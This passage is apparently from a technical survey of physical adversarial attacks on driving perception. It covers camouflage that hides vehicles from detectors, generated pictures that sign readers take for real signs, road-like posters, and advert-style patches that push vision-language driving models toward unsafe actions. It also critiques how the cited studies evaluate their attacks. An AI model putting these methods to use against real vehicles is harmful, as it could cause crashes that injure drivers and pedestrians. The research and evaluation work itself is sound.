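Against the spatial transformer trained on American signs, the attack meant to be visible produced a pattern that people could barely see. On screen, the network labelled the sign as a speed limit of 45 with 99.99% confidence, but it never did so when the researchers filmed the print. All the classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the pattern was already coarse. The attack therefore more likely failed in print because the pattern was faint than because it lost detail.

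### Is the trade-off a law?

*The Outline of Deception* calls the trade-off between a patch's effectiveness and its stealth inherent. One version of this claim is true by definition. If $A$ is the set of all possible patches, $N$ is the set of patches that look natural, and $S(p)$ is the success rate of patch $p$, then

$$\max_{p\in N} S(p) \;\le\; \max_{p\in A} S(p)$$

because every natural patch also belongs to $A$. But the two sides could be equal, and nobody knows either maximum. Researchers can compare only the patches that their methods have found, and better methods have narrowed the gap.

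Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff-NAT* that earlier methods produced weaker natural-looking patches because they searched too narrow a range of pictures. Those methods fixed an artistic style, stayed close to one chosen image, or used an image generator to produce a single subject, such as a dog. Diff-NAT also starts with a dog but adjusts both the generator's random starting point and the word for the subject, so the picture can drift towards other subjects.

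The researchers tested the method on six person detectors. It lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 4.37, compared with 9.70 for the best earlier natural-looking patch. It produced the lowest average precision on all six detectors when they designed the patch for the detector under test. An earlier method did better in 11 of 30 comparisons when they transferred patches to other detectors.

The choice of picture can easily create an apparent trade-off between looking natural and fooling the detector. In Yan and colleagues' tests with fixed prompts, a dog prompt lowered the score of the detector YOLOv3 to 24, while a sunflower field prompt lowered it only to 60. A team that had tried only sunflowers might have concluded that natural-looking patches don't work. Yan and colleagues also asked 45 people to pick the four most natural patches from a set, and 34 included the same Diff-NAT patch. This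 ranks the patches against each other but doesn't show that anyone would overlook that patch in the street.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports scores on the same collection of photographs for patches that don't have to resemble anything, including the well-known AdvPatch from 2019 and the new TriPatch. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

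| Detector | Diff-NAT (natural-looking) | AdvPatch | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 4.37 | 5.66 | 0.89 |
| YOLOv3 | 22.87 | 13.89 | 11.98 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 5.63 | 8.74 | 2.15 |
| YOLOv4 | 13.71 | 19.67 | 18.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | 31.99 | 39.41 | 28.40 |

Diff-NAT did better than AdvPatch on four of the five detectors but better than TriPatch on only one. The two papers give identical scores for some older patches, which suggests similar test conditions. Small differences between papers still mean little, because Bagley and colleagues measured 24.97 for AdvPatch against YOLOv2 on the same collection, more than four times the score in the table.

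Other work also suggests that the training method explains part of the gap. In *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) limited a patch to colours from its surroundings, which made it weaker. They then trained it to produce the same activity inside the detector as a patch with unlimited colours. This strengthened the patch without adding colours, lowering the average score across four detectors from 53.9 to 43.8, but it was still weaker than the unlimited patch.

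Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, made realistic patches that performed about as well as conventional ones, and *BadPatch* (2024) reports a similar result. *NatADiff* (2025) found that natural-looking altered images transferred between classifiers far better than faint noise did, but that comparison was done digitally and on whole images instead of patches.

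Shrestha and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that constraining a patch's appearance weakens the attack. With patch size and training effort held equal, their success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.1% when they required a patch to use coarse shapes and a limited palette and to stay close to an ordinary decal design. But in a separate test, limiting the colours to those their printer could reproduce made the attack stronger on three of six segmentation models and weaker on two of four detectors. The effect therefore depends on both the constraint and the target model.

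## Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle

A patch on a car door works only while a camera can see that door. According to *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023), researchers began covering the whole vehicle so that another car's cameras would miss it from any side. Many of the early patterns are garish, but researchers designed later ones to blend in better, some by optimising the paint on a 3D model and others by editing photographs.

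### Painting a 3D model

Nobody can repaint a real car thousands of times to find the best pattern, so researchers repaint a virtual one. A renderer is a program that turns a 3D model, the pattern on its surface (the texture) and a camera position into a picture. A differentiable renderer also computes how the picture would change if one point of the texture became slightly lighter or darker. Connected to a detector, it shows which changes to the paint would lower the detector's confidence. The attacker then looks for the texture that solves

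$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[L_{\text{atk}}\big(f(R(T,c))\big)\big] \;+\; \beta\, L_{\text{smooth}}(T) \;+\; \gamma\, L_{\text{colour}}(T)$$

Here $T$ is the texture, $c$ is a viewing condition, such as the camera's direction, height and distance, $R(T,c)$ is the vehicle rendered against a background, and $f$ is the detector. The first term is large when the detector finds the vehicle. It averages over many viewing conditions, as Athalye and colleagues did for their 3D-printed turtle. The smoothness term adds up the differences between neighbouring points of the texture, and the colour term keeps the texture's colours close to a chosen set. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much smoothness and colour count relative to evading detection.

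In ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues chose the most common colours in the background pictures. They also changed the attack term. Most earlier methods lowered only the detector's confidence in the correct label, which could leave a box around the car with a different label, such as "truck", and a planner would probably still brake for it. ACTIVE lowers the highest score for any kind of object, so that the box itself disappears.

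The earliest methods worked without a differentiable renderer. CAMOU (2019) trained a second network to imitate the rendering and detection, then used that network to search for a texture. DAS (2021) used a differentiable renderer and tried to divert the model's attention as well as people's. FCA (2021) extended the pattern over the car's full surface and placed the rendered car in simulated street scenes. DTA (2022) introduced a renderer that reproduces shadows and reflections. ACTIVE projects its texture onto the car from three directions instead of fitting it to one vehicle model's surface, so the same pattern can be used on different vehicles.

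How well a camouflage pattern works depends heavily on the quality of the renderer. FCA's pattern hid a car in FCA's own images, but when Suryanto and colleagues rendered the pattern in a more realistic graphics engine, the detector recognised the car normally.

Few of these patterns would pass for ordinary paint. Suryanto and colleagues call DTA's colourful mosaic unnatural and liken their own pattern to graffiti. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers scored the naturalness of vehicle camouflage out of ten, giving CAMOU an average of 2.4, DAS 2.6 and FCA 3.7. DAS scored poorly even though its designers meant it to escape human attention.

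### The worst view instead of the average

A camouflage can do well on average and still fail from certain directions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, mapped the failures of three earlier methods and found that similar camera angles defeated all of them. They therefore keep a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each viewing condition and train more often on the difficult ones, with a probability proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. They show that this amounts to minimising

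$$\tau \log \sum_i \exp\big(L(T,c_i)/\tau\big)$$

where $L(T,c_i)$ is the attack loss in condition $c_i$. When $\tau$ is small, the result is close to the loss in the worst condition. With two views whose losses are 1 and 3, and $\tau = 1$, the average is 2 but this expression gives 3.13, and the harder view receives 88% of the training.

Lou and colleagues also modelled the vehicle from pictures taken from many sides, describing its paint and lighting separately so that they could change the lighting during the optimisation. They tested the pattern in simulated pictures from every side of the car, in six kinds of weather and at distances of 5 to 20 metres. The average AP50 of six detectors fell from 61.3 for the plain car to 6.8, about half the score with the best earlier pattern. The average was 12.6 without the relighting and 9.7 without the focus on difficult views.

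The pattern had been optimised on only one of the six detectors, YOLOv3. It transferred much less well to two large general-purpose vision models, lowering the score from 89.9 to 74.2 on DINO and from 93.9 to 67.5 on GLIP.

In a physical test, the researchers put printed stickers on a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs under three levels of light. Their pattern lowered YOLOv3's score from 91.3 to 28.4, and the next most effective pattern, ACTIVE, lowered it to 32.8. Simulation results did not reliably predict how well the rival patterns would work on the model car. In simulation, a pattern called GCAC lowered YOLOv3's score to 12.1, compared with 19.3 for ACTIVE. On the model car, the score with GCAC was 56.2, and it was 81.5 in low light.

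The camera positions are more typical of a camera mounted on a drone or lamp post than one in a car. The camera looked down at the model car at an angle of 30 or 60 degrees, and eight of the ten simulated camera angles were 20 degrees or steeper. A windscreen camera looks down at a car ten metres ahead at an angle of less than 10 degrees. Lou and colleagues did not test how the pattern looks to people.

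### Bird's-eye maps and models that answer in words

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacked models that combine pictures from several cameras into a bird's-eye map. They simulated each scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once without it. The model turns the two versions into grids of numbers, $B^{\text{car}}$ and $B^{\text{empty}}$, and the attack shrinks the difference between them in an area $M$ around the car:

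$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|B^{\text{car}}_i - B^{\text{empty}}_i\big|$$

If the difference reached zero, the map would show an empty road. The restriction to $M$ is essential because the car takes up only about 3% of the map. When the researchers compared the whole map instead, the target model's score for detecting the car hardly changed, from 61.8 to 61.2. With the restriction it fell to 19.1. (These scores count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true one, so they are not AP50.)

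Patterns designed for single-camera detectors had little effect on the same model. The best of them lowered the score to 55.9, and a patch lowered it only to 60.1, which supports covering the whole vehicle. The new pattern also transferred to four related detectors, lowering their scores from 51–75 to 28–38. Lyu and colleagues had briefly retrained all these models on simulator images because the original versions performed poorly on such images.

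They then covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and recorded it with six cameras, arranged as on a well-known research vehicle. The target model missed the camouflaged car in 49.6% of the cases where it had detected the car in normal paint. Three models that weren't used to design the pattern missed it 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for an earlier camouflage called CNCA. This is stronger evidence about real roads than a test on a scale-model car, although each paint scheme had only 150 samples.

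In simulation, the misses depended heavily on where the vehicle was. In one direction, the score was 0.1 at 40 metres and 64.1 at 15 metres. A tracker could bridge most misses if they came at random, but a car that follows another at a steady distance keeps almost the same view of it, so it could miss the vehicle for many frames in a row.

Lyu and colleagues did not run tests with people. Only the smoothness term in their method addressed appearance, and it also made the attack stronger, especially at long range. A smooth texture therefore doesn't mean that the designer weakened the attack to make it look natural.

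Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed camouflage to attack Dolphins, a model that takes a driving scene as input and answers in text. Because free text has no single score to lower, they made the model's internal representation of the camouflaged car as different as possible from that of the plain car, so that the attack would work whatever the user asked. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests. The average was 54%, compared with 24% for the best earlier pattern.

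The tests scored written answers, so they don't show what a car would have done. The attack worked mainly with full access to the model. It weakened with distance and as the camera dropped towards the height of a car's own cameras, and the lowest angle tested was still 22.5 degrees downward. Kong and colleagues did not ask people about the pattern either.

### Restyling a photograph

Image editing avoids the need for a 3D model. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, introduced AdvCam, which builds on style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another. AdvCam minimises

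$$L = (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

The style term $L_s$ is small when the altered area resembles a reference picture, such as one of stains or snow. A network measures style by recording which visual features tend to occur together, regardless of position, so it captures texture but not layout. The content term $L_c$ keeps the object recognisable, and $L_m$ smooths the result. The adversarial term $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to appearance.

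In the human test, 130 online participants saw altered images one at a time and judged whether each looked "natural and realistic". They judged that 80.7% of the AdvCam images did, compared with 77.3% of images with noise of up to 16 levels and 19.0% of images with patches. Each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 points or slightly more, so AdvCam's lead over noise may be due to chance, but its lead over patches is not. Duan and colleagues report no rating for unaltered photographs, so it is hard to tell how close AdvCam's rating is to that of a genuine picture. The images showed objects such as rubbish bins, backpacks and mailboxes, not road scenes.

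Fang and colleagues restyled whole vehicles with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In their image-level style, the vehicle matches its immediate surroundings. In their scene-level style, it resembles something common in that kind of place. For example, a vehicle in the countryside might look like grass, and a boat on a lake might look like water.

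They trained the generator in two stages. It first learned to restyle vehicles while keeping their light and dark areas in place, which preserves their shape. The researchers then added a penalty for vehicles that a detector still found, and another for colours that drifted from those produced in the first stage. Training everything at once worked less well. Early on, the generator often failed to draw the vehicle, and this counted as a successful attack because the detector found no vehicle.

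The main test used 400 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday pictures. The table shows the AP50 of two detectors. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the image-level style and the second for the scene-level style.

| Change to the vehicles | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Noise (DiffAttack) | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Noise (TOG) | 72.5 | 80.0 |
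| Patch (NAP) | 75.4 | 87.1 |
| Patch (BadPatch) | 73.8 | 84.4 |
| Restyling with AdvCam | 64.7 / 66.4 | 70.5 / 68.3 |
| Restyling with Diff-PGD | 61.1 / 64.6 | 68.5 / 68.5 |
| Restyling by Fang and colleagues | 15.0 / 16.6 | 19.2 / 12.5 |

The drop is far larger than for noise or patches, but the comparison with patches is uneven because the generator repainted all of each vehicle, with a new design for every photograph, while the patch attack used a single patch, smaller than the vehicle, for all of them. AdvCam and Diff-PGD are fairer comparisons because they also restyle each picture separately, although they were designed to fool classifiers. Part of the effect comes from the unusual paint. With no term aimed at the detector, restyling alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score to between 65 and 67, which accounts for over a quarter of the full drop.

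Designs made with Faster R-CNN also transferred to three other detectors, lowering their scores from around 90 to between 30 and 40. On aerial photographs of New Zealand, the scores of the two target detectors fell from about 98 to between 11 and 28.

None of these pictures came from a driving camera, and the COCO "vehicles" include aeroplanes and boats. In the physical test, the researchers projected images onto 3D-printed miniatures in a nearly dark room and photographed them from close to the projector. All 15 attacks succeeded, but the confidence threshold for a detection was high. In the COCO scenes it was 0.806, so a vehicle detected with a confidence of 0.7 counted as hidden. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. It therefore lacks the robustness to viewpoint that led researchers to cover whole vehicles.

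The preference study has a different weakness because it compared attacks only with one another. Participants saw three edited versions of a picture and chose the one that best matched the reference area. They preferred Fang and colleagues' version in 53.1% of image-level cases and 85.3% of scene-level cases, compared with 36.5% and 11.7% for Diff-PGD and 10.4% and 3.0% for AdvCam. The preferred version may still have looked odd, and a box showed participants where the vehicle was. In a second study, participants chose the vehicle that looked most natural in its scene, but the alternatives were versions of the same method with parts removed. As with the Diff-NAT patch, these results don't show that anyone would overlook the preferred version.

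Research on animal camouflage offers a better model for such a test. *SeamCam* (2026) measures camouflage by how hard an animal is to find rather than how closely it resembles the background, and its scores agreed well with the judgements of 94 participants. For vehicles, researchers could show people ordinary street scenes without mentioning camouflage and record how many remark on the painted car.

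### Rewarding a natural look

Xie and colleagues started with a texture that resembles simulated city backgrounds. They then optimised it both to draw a vision model's attention away from the vehicle and to look natural, as scored by a second network. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, they trained this second network on 5,000 images rated by the multimodal model GPT-4o.

The finished texture lowered the scores of four detectors from between 48 and 61 to between 12 and 28. The volunteers gave it 6.0 out of ten, far above CAMOU, DAS and FCA. An earlier design called DAC received 6.1 but was less effective against all four detectors. Making the texture look natural reduced its effect on three of the detectors, whose scores fell to between 4 and 12 when the terms for appearance were left out.

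The volunteers only rated images and never had to spot the vehicle in traffic, so their ratings don't show whether it would go "unnoticed", the word used in the title. GPT-4o rated the camouflaged vehicles higher than the plain ones (5.9 versus 5.2), which is odd because an unaltered vehicle should look at least as natural as a camouflaged one.

In a physical test, the researchers covered a toy truck with printed paper and photographed it on asphalt. GroundingDINO's score fell from 92.2 to 80.2, but YOLOv8's rose from 73.9 to 83.8, so the attack failed against YOLOv8.

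| Study | Target | Physical test | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Image classifier | Patterns on printed paper | Whether an image looked natural |
| Fang and colleagues | Vehicle detectors | Projection onto miniatures | Which of three edits matched best or looked most natural |
| Xie and colleagues | Object detectors | Toy truck | Naturalness out of ten |
| Lou and colleagues | Object detectors | 1:24 model car | Nothing |
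| Lyu and colleagues | Bird's-eye-view models | Full-size car | Nothing |
| Kong and colleagues | Vision-language driving model | None | Nothing |

No study in the table measured both the strength of a camouflage on a real vehicle and its effect on observers. Only one team camouflaged a full-size car, and it did not ask people how the car looked. The teams that did ask people used pictures, paper and miniatures.

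### Matching a moving background

A moving car may pass hedges, walls and open sky within a minute, and two cameras on different sides of it see different backgrounds at the same moment. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a moving vehicle painted in their image-level style would need continual repainting.

Xie and colleagues fitted their starting texture to many backgrounds at once by minimising the average squared difference. Leaving aside shading and perspective, that average splits into two parts:

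$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|T-B_j\|^2 \;=\; \|T-\bar B\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|B_j-\bar B\|^2$$

Here $B_j$ is one of $N$ backgrounds and $\bar B$ is their average. Painting the car in the average colours removes the first part. The second part measures how much the backgrounds differ from one another, and no paint can reduce it. Suppose a car passes a dark hedge, a road surface and a bright sky, with brightness levels of 60, 120 and 210 out of 255. The best single paint is a mid-grey of 130, which typically differs from the background by about 62 levels.

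That car would not blend in, but grey cars are common. The volunteers rated seven designs for naturalness and gave the highest score, 6.3, to the fitted texture as it was before Xie and colleagues turned it into an attack.

The scene-level style also addresses this problem, because it matches a kind of place instead of one spot. Fang and colleagues tested it by pasting ten vehicles into five new backgrounds each, with different weather and seasons. Faster R-CNN's AP50 was 99.5 for the plain vehicles and 38.2 for the camouflaged ones, so the attack on the detector still worked in new places. They did not ask participants whether the vehicles still looked right. In urban scenes the style came from buildings, so a car could match the colours of a street but still attract attention because it was painted like a façade.

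Camouflage for a vehicle in traffic may work better if people take it for decoration, because it would then not need to match the background. Xie and colleagues contrast the dizzying wraps on prototype cars, which signal that someone is hiding something, with cars covered in anime characters, which attract attention but pass for decoration.

Even then, disguise would help the attacker less than it does with a sticker on a sign. A supervising driver will usually see a car ahead however it is painted, and can brake for it. Anyone driving the camouflaged car also risks being hit by cars that fail to detect it. Ordinary-looking camouflage could still help the attacker avoid attention from police and other road users, but the number plate would lead a suspicious investigator to the owner.

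## Signs, posters and light that pass for ordinary surroundings

A car wrapped in cartoon characters attracts attention but passes for decoration, and attacks beside the road can be disguised in the same way. Streets are full of posters, murals, worn signs and shadows that people see without thinking about them, so an attack that resembles one of these can stay in plain view. Some researchers print such attacks, while others change the light that reaches the camera or how the camera records it.

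### Pictures that a sign reader takes for signs

Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to alter a real sign. An appearance attack adds a false one, a picture that the car's sign reader detects as a stop sign or speed limit but people take for something else. A false 5 km/h limit on a fast road could make a car brake suddenly, and the car behind might hit it. The attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign, so a road crew inspecting the signs would find nothing wrong.

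DiffSign, the method in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, makes these pictures with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns a written description into an image. The description includes a sign's usual shape and colour but replaces the lettering with something else, such as a painted ghost. The researchers leave the model itself unchanged and adjust mainly the random noise that it starts from, so as to minimise

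$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ \tau - c_i)^2, \qquad L_s = 1-\cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(X),\,E_{\text{text}}(m)\big)$$

The detection term $L_d$ is an average over the $n$ boxes that best overlap the picture. $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that box $i$ contains the chosen sign, and $\tau$ is the minimum confidence at which the detector reports a sign. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a box with confidence 0.3 contributes 0.04 to the average, and a box with confidence 0.6 contributes nothing.

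The similarity term $L_s$ uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and text into lists of numbers. The lists for an image and a text are close together when their meanings match. $X$ is the image and $m$ is only the unusual part of the description, here the ghost. The term keeps the ghost in the picture and discourages the word "STOP".

Fewer than 1% of the digital attacks succeeded without the detection term. Removing the similarity term slightly raised the success rate of the stop-sign attacks, to 88.6%, but the pictures then often contained the word "STOP". The similarity term therefore serves to deceive people.

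The method also depends on how well the image model can draw the sign being imitated. Stable Diffusion can draw a stop sign but is much less able to draw Chinese speed-limit signs, and only 14.6% of the attacks that imitated one succeeded. Starting from a picture of the real sign instead of random noise raised the rate to 82.5%.

To find out why people and detectors disagree, the researchers omitted one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign and showed the resulting pictures to 100 people and a detector.

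| Feature left out | How often people saw a stop sign | How often the detector saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Lettering | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

Lettering was the feature, of the four tested singly, that mattered most to people and least to the detector. A detector can learn to find most stop signs in its training photographs by shape and colour, without using the lettering. Each row is based on only three pictures, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

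### Two questions for 121 people

In the main user study, 121 people were asked two questions about pictures from DiffSign and earlier methods: whether the image contained a real sign of the relevant type, and whether it was "likely to appear in daily life."

Among the earlier methods, NDD also uses an image model but has no term that steers the picture towards fooling a detector. SIB and FTE adjust individual pixels.

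| Picture | People who saw a real sign | People who thought it likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | not reported |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| NDD without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| FTE | not reported | 14% |

NDD's pictures with the word "STOP" seemed the most ordinary, mainly because they looked like stop signs. A human driver might stop for these pictures too, so they don't exploit a difference between people and machines.

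An appearance attack succeeds only if the same person sees no real sign and finds the picture ordinary. For DiffSign, 79% saw no real sign and 41% found the picture ordinary. If the same people answered both questions about the same pictures, between 20% and 41% gave both answers for DiffSign, and between 0% and 32% did for NDD with the word "STOP".

DiffSign's pictures therefore scored better than the others that people did not mistake for signs, but most participants still thought DiffSign's pictures were unlikely in daily life. With 121 answers, the 41% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It is also hard to judge without a comparable figure for genuine signs or ordinary street art. An unlikely picture may still cause no alarm, since people often see unusual murals and adverts.

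### DiffSign outdoors and in production cars

The researchers printed the pictures at about the size of a traffic sign and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. Averaged over all conditions, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The speed-limit picture succeeded in at least 96% of frames in each kind of light. The stop-sign picture succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

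These figures are for YOLOv5, the detector the researchers used to design the pictures. In sunshine and from straight ahead, the stop-sign picture also fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. But the weakest result was much lower, with YOLOv4 reporting the false sign in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres.

Two production vehicles were a harder test because the researchers had no access to their software. One vehicle couldn't read stop signs, so they used a false 5 km/h speed limit and, on one vehicle, a false "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each arrangement ten times on a sunny afternoon while someone in the back seat watched the displays. They cleared the memory between runs because a 2025 study had found that commercial sign readers store the signs they detect. The false sign appeared in 97% of the runs.

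This is strong evidence of transfer to real products, although it covers only two vehicles and two kinds of sign. A symbol on the dashboard also doesn't show that the car would have slowed down. The researchers tested that in simulation, where the car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs and never for the pictures from NDD or SIB. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In their outdoor videos, a detector recognised the DiffSign picture from 30 metres but the SIB picture only from about 15 metres.

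### The edge of a sign

TSEP-Attack, the method in *The Outline of Deception*, alters a real sign but leaves its number or symbol alone. It changes a thin ring along the border, which covers less than 10% of the image on average. The idea is that drivers look at the middle of a sign, while a classifier may rely heavily on edges and outlines. A network generates the pattern for the ring, and its training minimises

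$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{colour}} + g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2 L_{\text{texture}}$$

$\Delta E$ is the difference between the average colours of the ring and its surroundings, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The factor $g$ is near zero while the colours differ strongly and approaches one as they converge, so the network matches colour first and texture later. But the main colour penalty starts only when $\Delta E$ exceeds 12, which allows a ring that people can see, since differences of 10 or more are clearly noticeable according to the guide the researchers cite.

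The researchers measured concealment with formulas that compare the altered image with the original, and reported no tests with people. On structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the edge ring scored 0.929 and an ordinary square patch of the type designed by Brown and colleagues scored 0.959. These formulas average over the whole image, so a small garish patch can score better than a larger one that blends in.

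In digital tests on 265 sign images, the attack's best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%, with any wrong label counted as a success. For the physical test, the researchers photographed prints on A4 paper from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs. The attack then succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the classifier used to design it and in 43% to 52% against the other three.

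A4 paper is about 21 cm wide. At 1.5 metres, it takes up as much of the camera's view as a 76 cm sign at about 5.4 metres, which is much closer than the 15 metres allowed for braking in the stop-sign model described earlier. Even over this short range, success fell with distance, so the test gives little reason to expect the ring to work when a car must decide whether to stop.

### Posters that look like road

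*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvRoad, a method for designing car-sized posters that resemble the road surface. Placed on the ground, the posters make a detector report a vehicle where there is none.

It trains two networks against each other. A generator draws posters, and a discriminator learns to tell them apart from more than 2,000 pictures of real road taken from a drone. The generator minimises

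$$L_G = L_{\text{style}} + \lambda L_{\text{ghost}}$$

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the poster as real road, and the second is small when the detector detects a vehicle at the poster's position. The researchers then freeze the generator and search for the input that produces the most effective poster for one scene. They keep the search close to its starting point so the poster still looks like road.

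In tests on six versions of detectors that build a bird's-eye map, posters 7 to 10 metres from the car caused false reports of a vehicle within two metres of the poster's centre in 37% to 63% of attempts. Unoptimised flat photographs of real vehicles also caused false detections in 6% to 45% of attempts.

An earlier poster that was not designed to look like road succeeded more often than AdvRoad. Its success rate was 91% against the detector BEVDet, compared with 62.6% for AdvRoad, and 82.6% against the detector BEVFormer, compared with 44.5%. Looking like road reduced the success rate by about 28 points against BEVDet and 38 against BEVFormer.

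Even the 62.6% success rate required a new poster for every scene. Posters taken straight from the generator succeeded in only 23.4% of attempts against BEVDet. An attacker could fit a poster to one stretch of road, but the light and traffic there would keep changing.

The physical test used one printed poster and a detector that the researchers had trained for their own camera. The false vehicle appeared in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. A car at 30 miles per hour crosses the tested range of 7 to 10 metres in about 0.22 seconds, or about seven frames at 30 frames a second. The researchers expect the car's software to ignore objects that appear in only one or two frames. If it does, the false vehicle might not last long enough to cause braking.

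LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look, was 0.147 for AdvRoad posters against BEVDet and 0.207 for the vehicle photographs, where lower means less different. This supports the claim that AdvRoad posters change the scene less, although the score does not come from human judgements. The printed poster differed in colour from the road around it, and a driver might notice its outline or creases even if the texture was convincing.

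### Patches where people expect adverts

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) disguised patches by placing them on simulated billboards and bus shelters, where people expect large, bright images. The patches began as random noise, and nothing in the optimisation made them look like adverts. A weak smoothness term only made them easier to print.

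The black-box attack targeted three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, and used only their written answers. The researchers made many small random changes to a patch, checked which ones brought the answer closer in meaning to a chosen unsafe sentence, and adjusted the patch accordingly. Each patch took about 6,000 queries, which would be difficult to make if a manufacturer did not let outsiders query its model.

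In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and the patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car was on a motorway, and the aim was a right turn towards a concrete barrier. Across both scenarios, the models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The errors typically lasted six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart, so a tracker that bridges brief gaps would not correct them.

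The patches did more than hide the pedestrian. With a patch in view, LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian or the crossing in 48.2% of frames, but it recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. These total more than 100%, so the model did both in at least 16% of frames.

A companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), tested each patch on the two models it was not designed for. Success rates were 58% to 72% at the crossing and 62% to 74% on the motorway. The study also reports transfer rates of 73% to 91%, which are relative to a patch's success on the model it was designed for. Each combination had five simulated runs.

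Both studies scored the models' recommendations in a simulator, and neither used a printed patch or a real screen. The researchers describe the patches as plausible adverts but did not ask people whether they found them plausible. Coloured noise might pass for a broken screen or an odd marketing campaign. The company that rents out the advertising space would be harder to fool, because it knows which adverts its customers have ordered.

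### Shadows and infrared light

A shadow can change a sign without leaving anything on it. In a simple model, it multiplies the brightness of the pixels it covers by a constant $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + k\,M\odot x$$

As in a patch attack, the mask $M$ marks the affected area, but the attacker can choose only the shadow's shape and darkness. Human vision largely compensates for uneven light, so a white wall half in shade still looks white. In a classifier's input, the shadow lowers pixel values and adds an edge across the sign. If its training data contained few such edges, the classifier may treat this one as part of the symbol.

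ShadowAttack (2022) searches for shadow shapes that cause a classifier to make errors, using only the classifier's outputs. *The Outline of Deception* reports that it worked about as well as the edge rings against one classifier. ShadowAttack changed the average pixel about three times as much (19.1 versus 6.3), but this measure doesn't account for most people being used to seeing shadows on signs. A 2024 attack on lane detectors instead shaped the patches of sunlight between shadows.

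Shadow attacks need strong light from one direction, so clouds can stop them. The sun also moves about 15 degrees an hour, which would shift the shadow of an object one metre from a 76 cm wide sign by roughly 25 cm, a third of the sign's width. The attacker needs something to cast the shadow, and that object may attract more attention than the shadow itself.

People see almost nothing at wavelengths beyond about 750 nanometres, but the silicon in a camera sensor responds up to about 1,000. Infrared light reflected from a sign can therefore appear as a bright or coloured area in the camera's image while the sign looks unchanged to a person standing beside it. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used infrared laser light this way on traffic signs in *Invisible Reflections* (2024).

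An infrared attack is imperceptible to people rather than merely inconspicuous, but many cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light, which would remove most of the effect. Other cameras let some of it through to see better in the dark. The beam also has to stay on the sign, unobstructed, while the car approaches.

Daylight weakens any attack that adds light. The relative change in a surface's brightness is roughly the added light divided by the light already there. DiffSign reports measurements of about 18,000 lux in sunshine, 7,000 under cloud and 80 at night. At those levels, a visible projection that added 500 lux would brighten a surface by about 3% in sunshine and 7% under cloud, but it would make the surface about seven times as bright at night. Sunlight also contains infrared light, so it weakens infrared attacks in a similar way.

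### A patch that works only when triggered

Most patches affect every vulnerable car that passes, so a test car sent along the route could reveal them. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch that stays harmless until the attacker uses sound to blur the victim's camera image.

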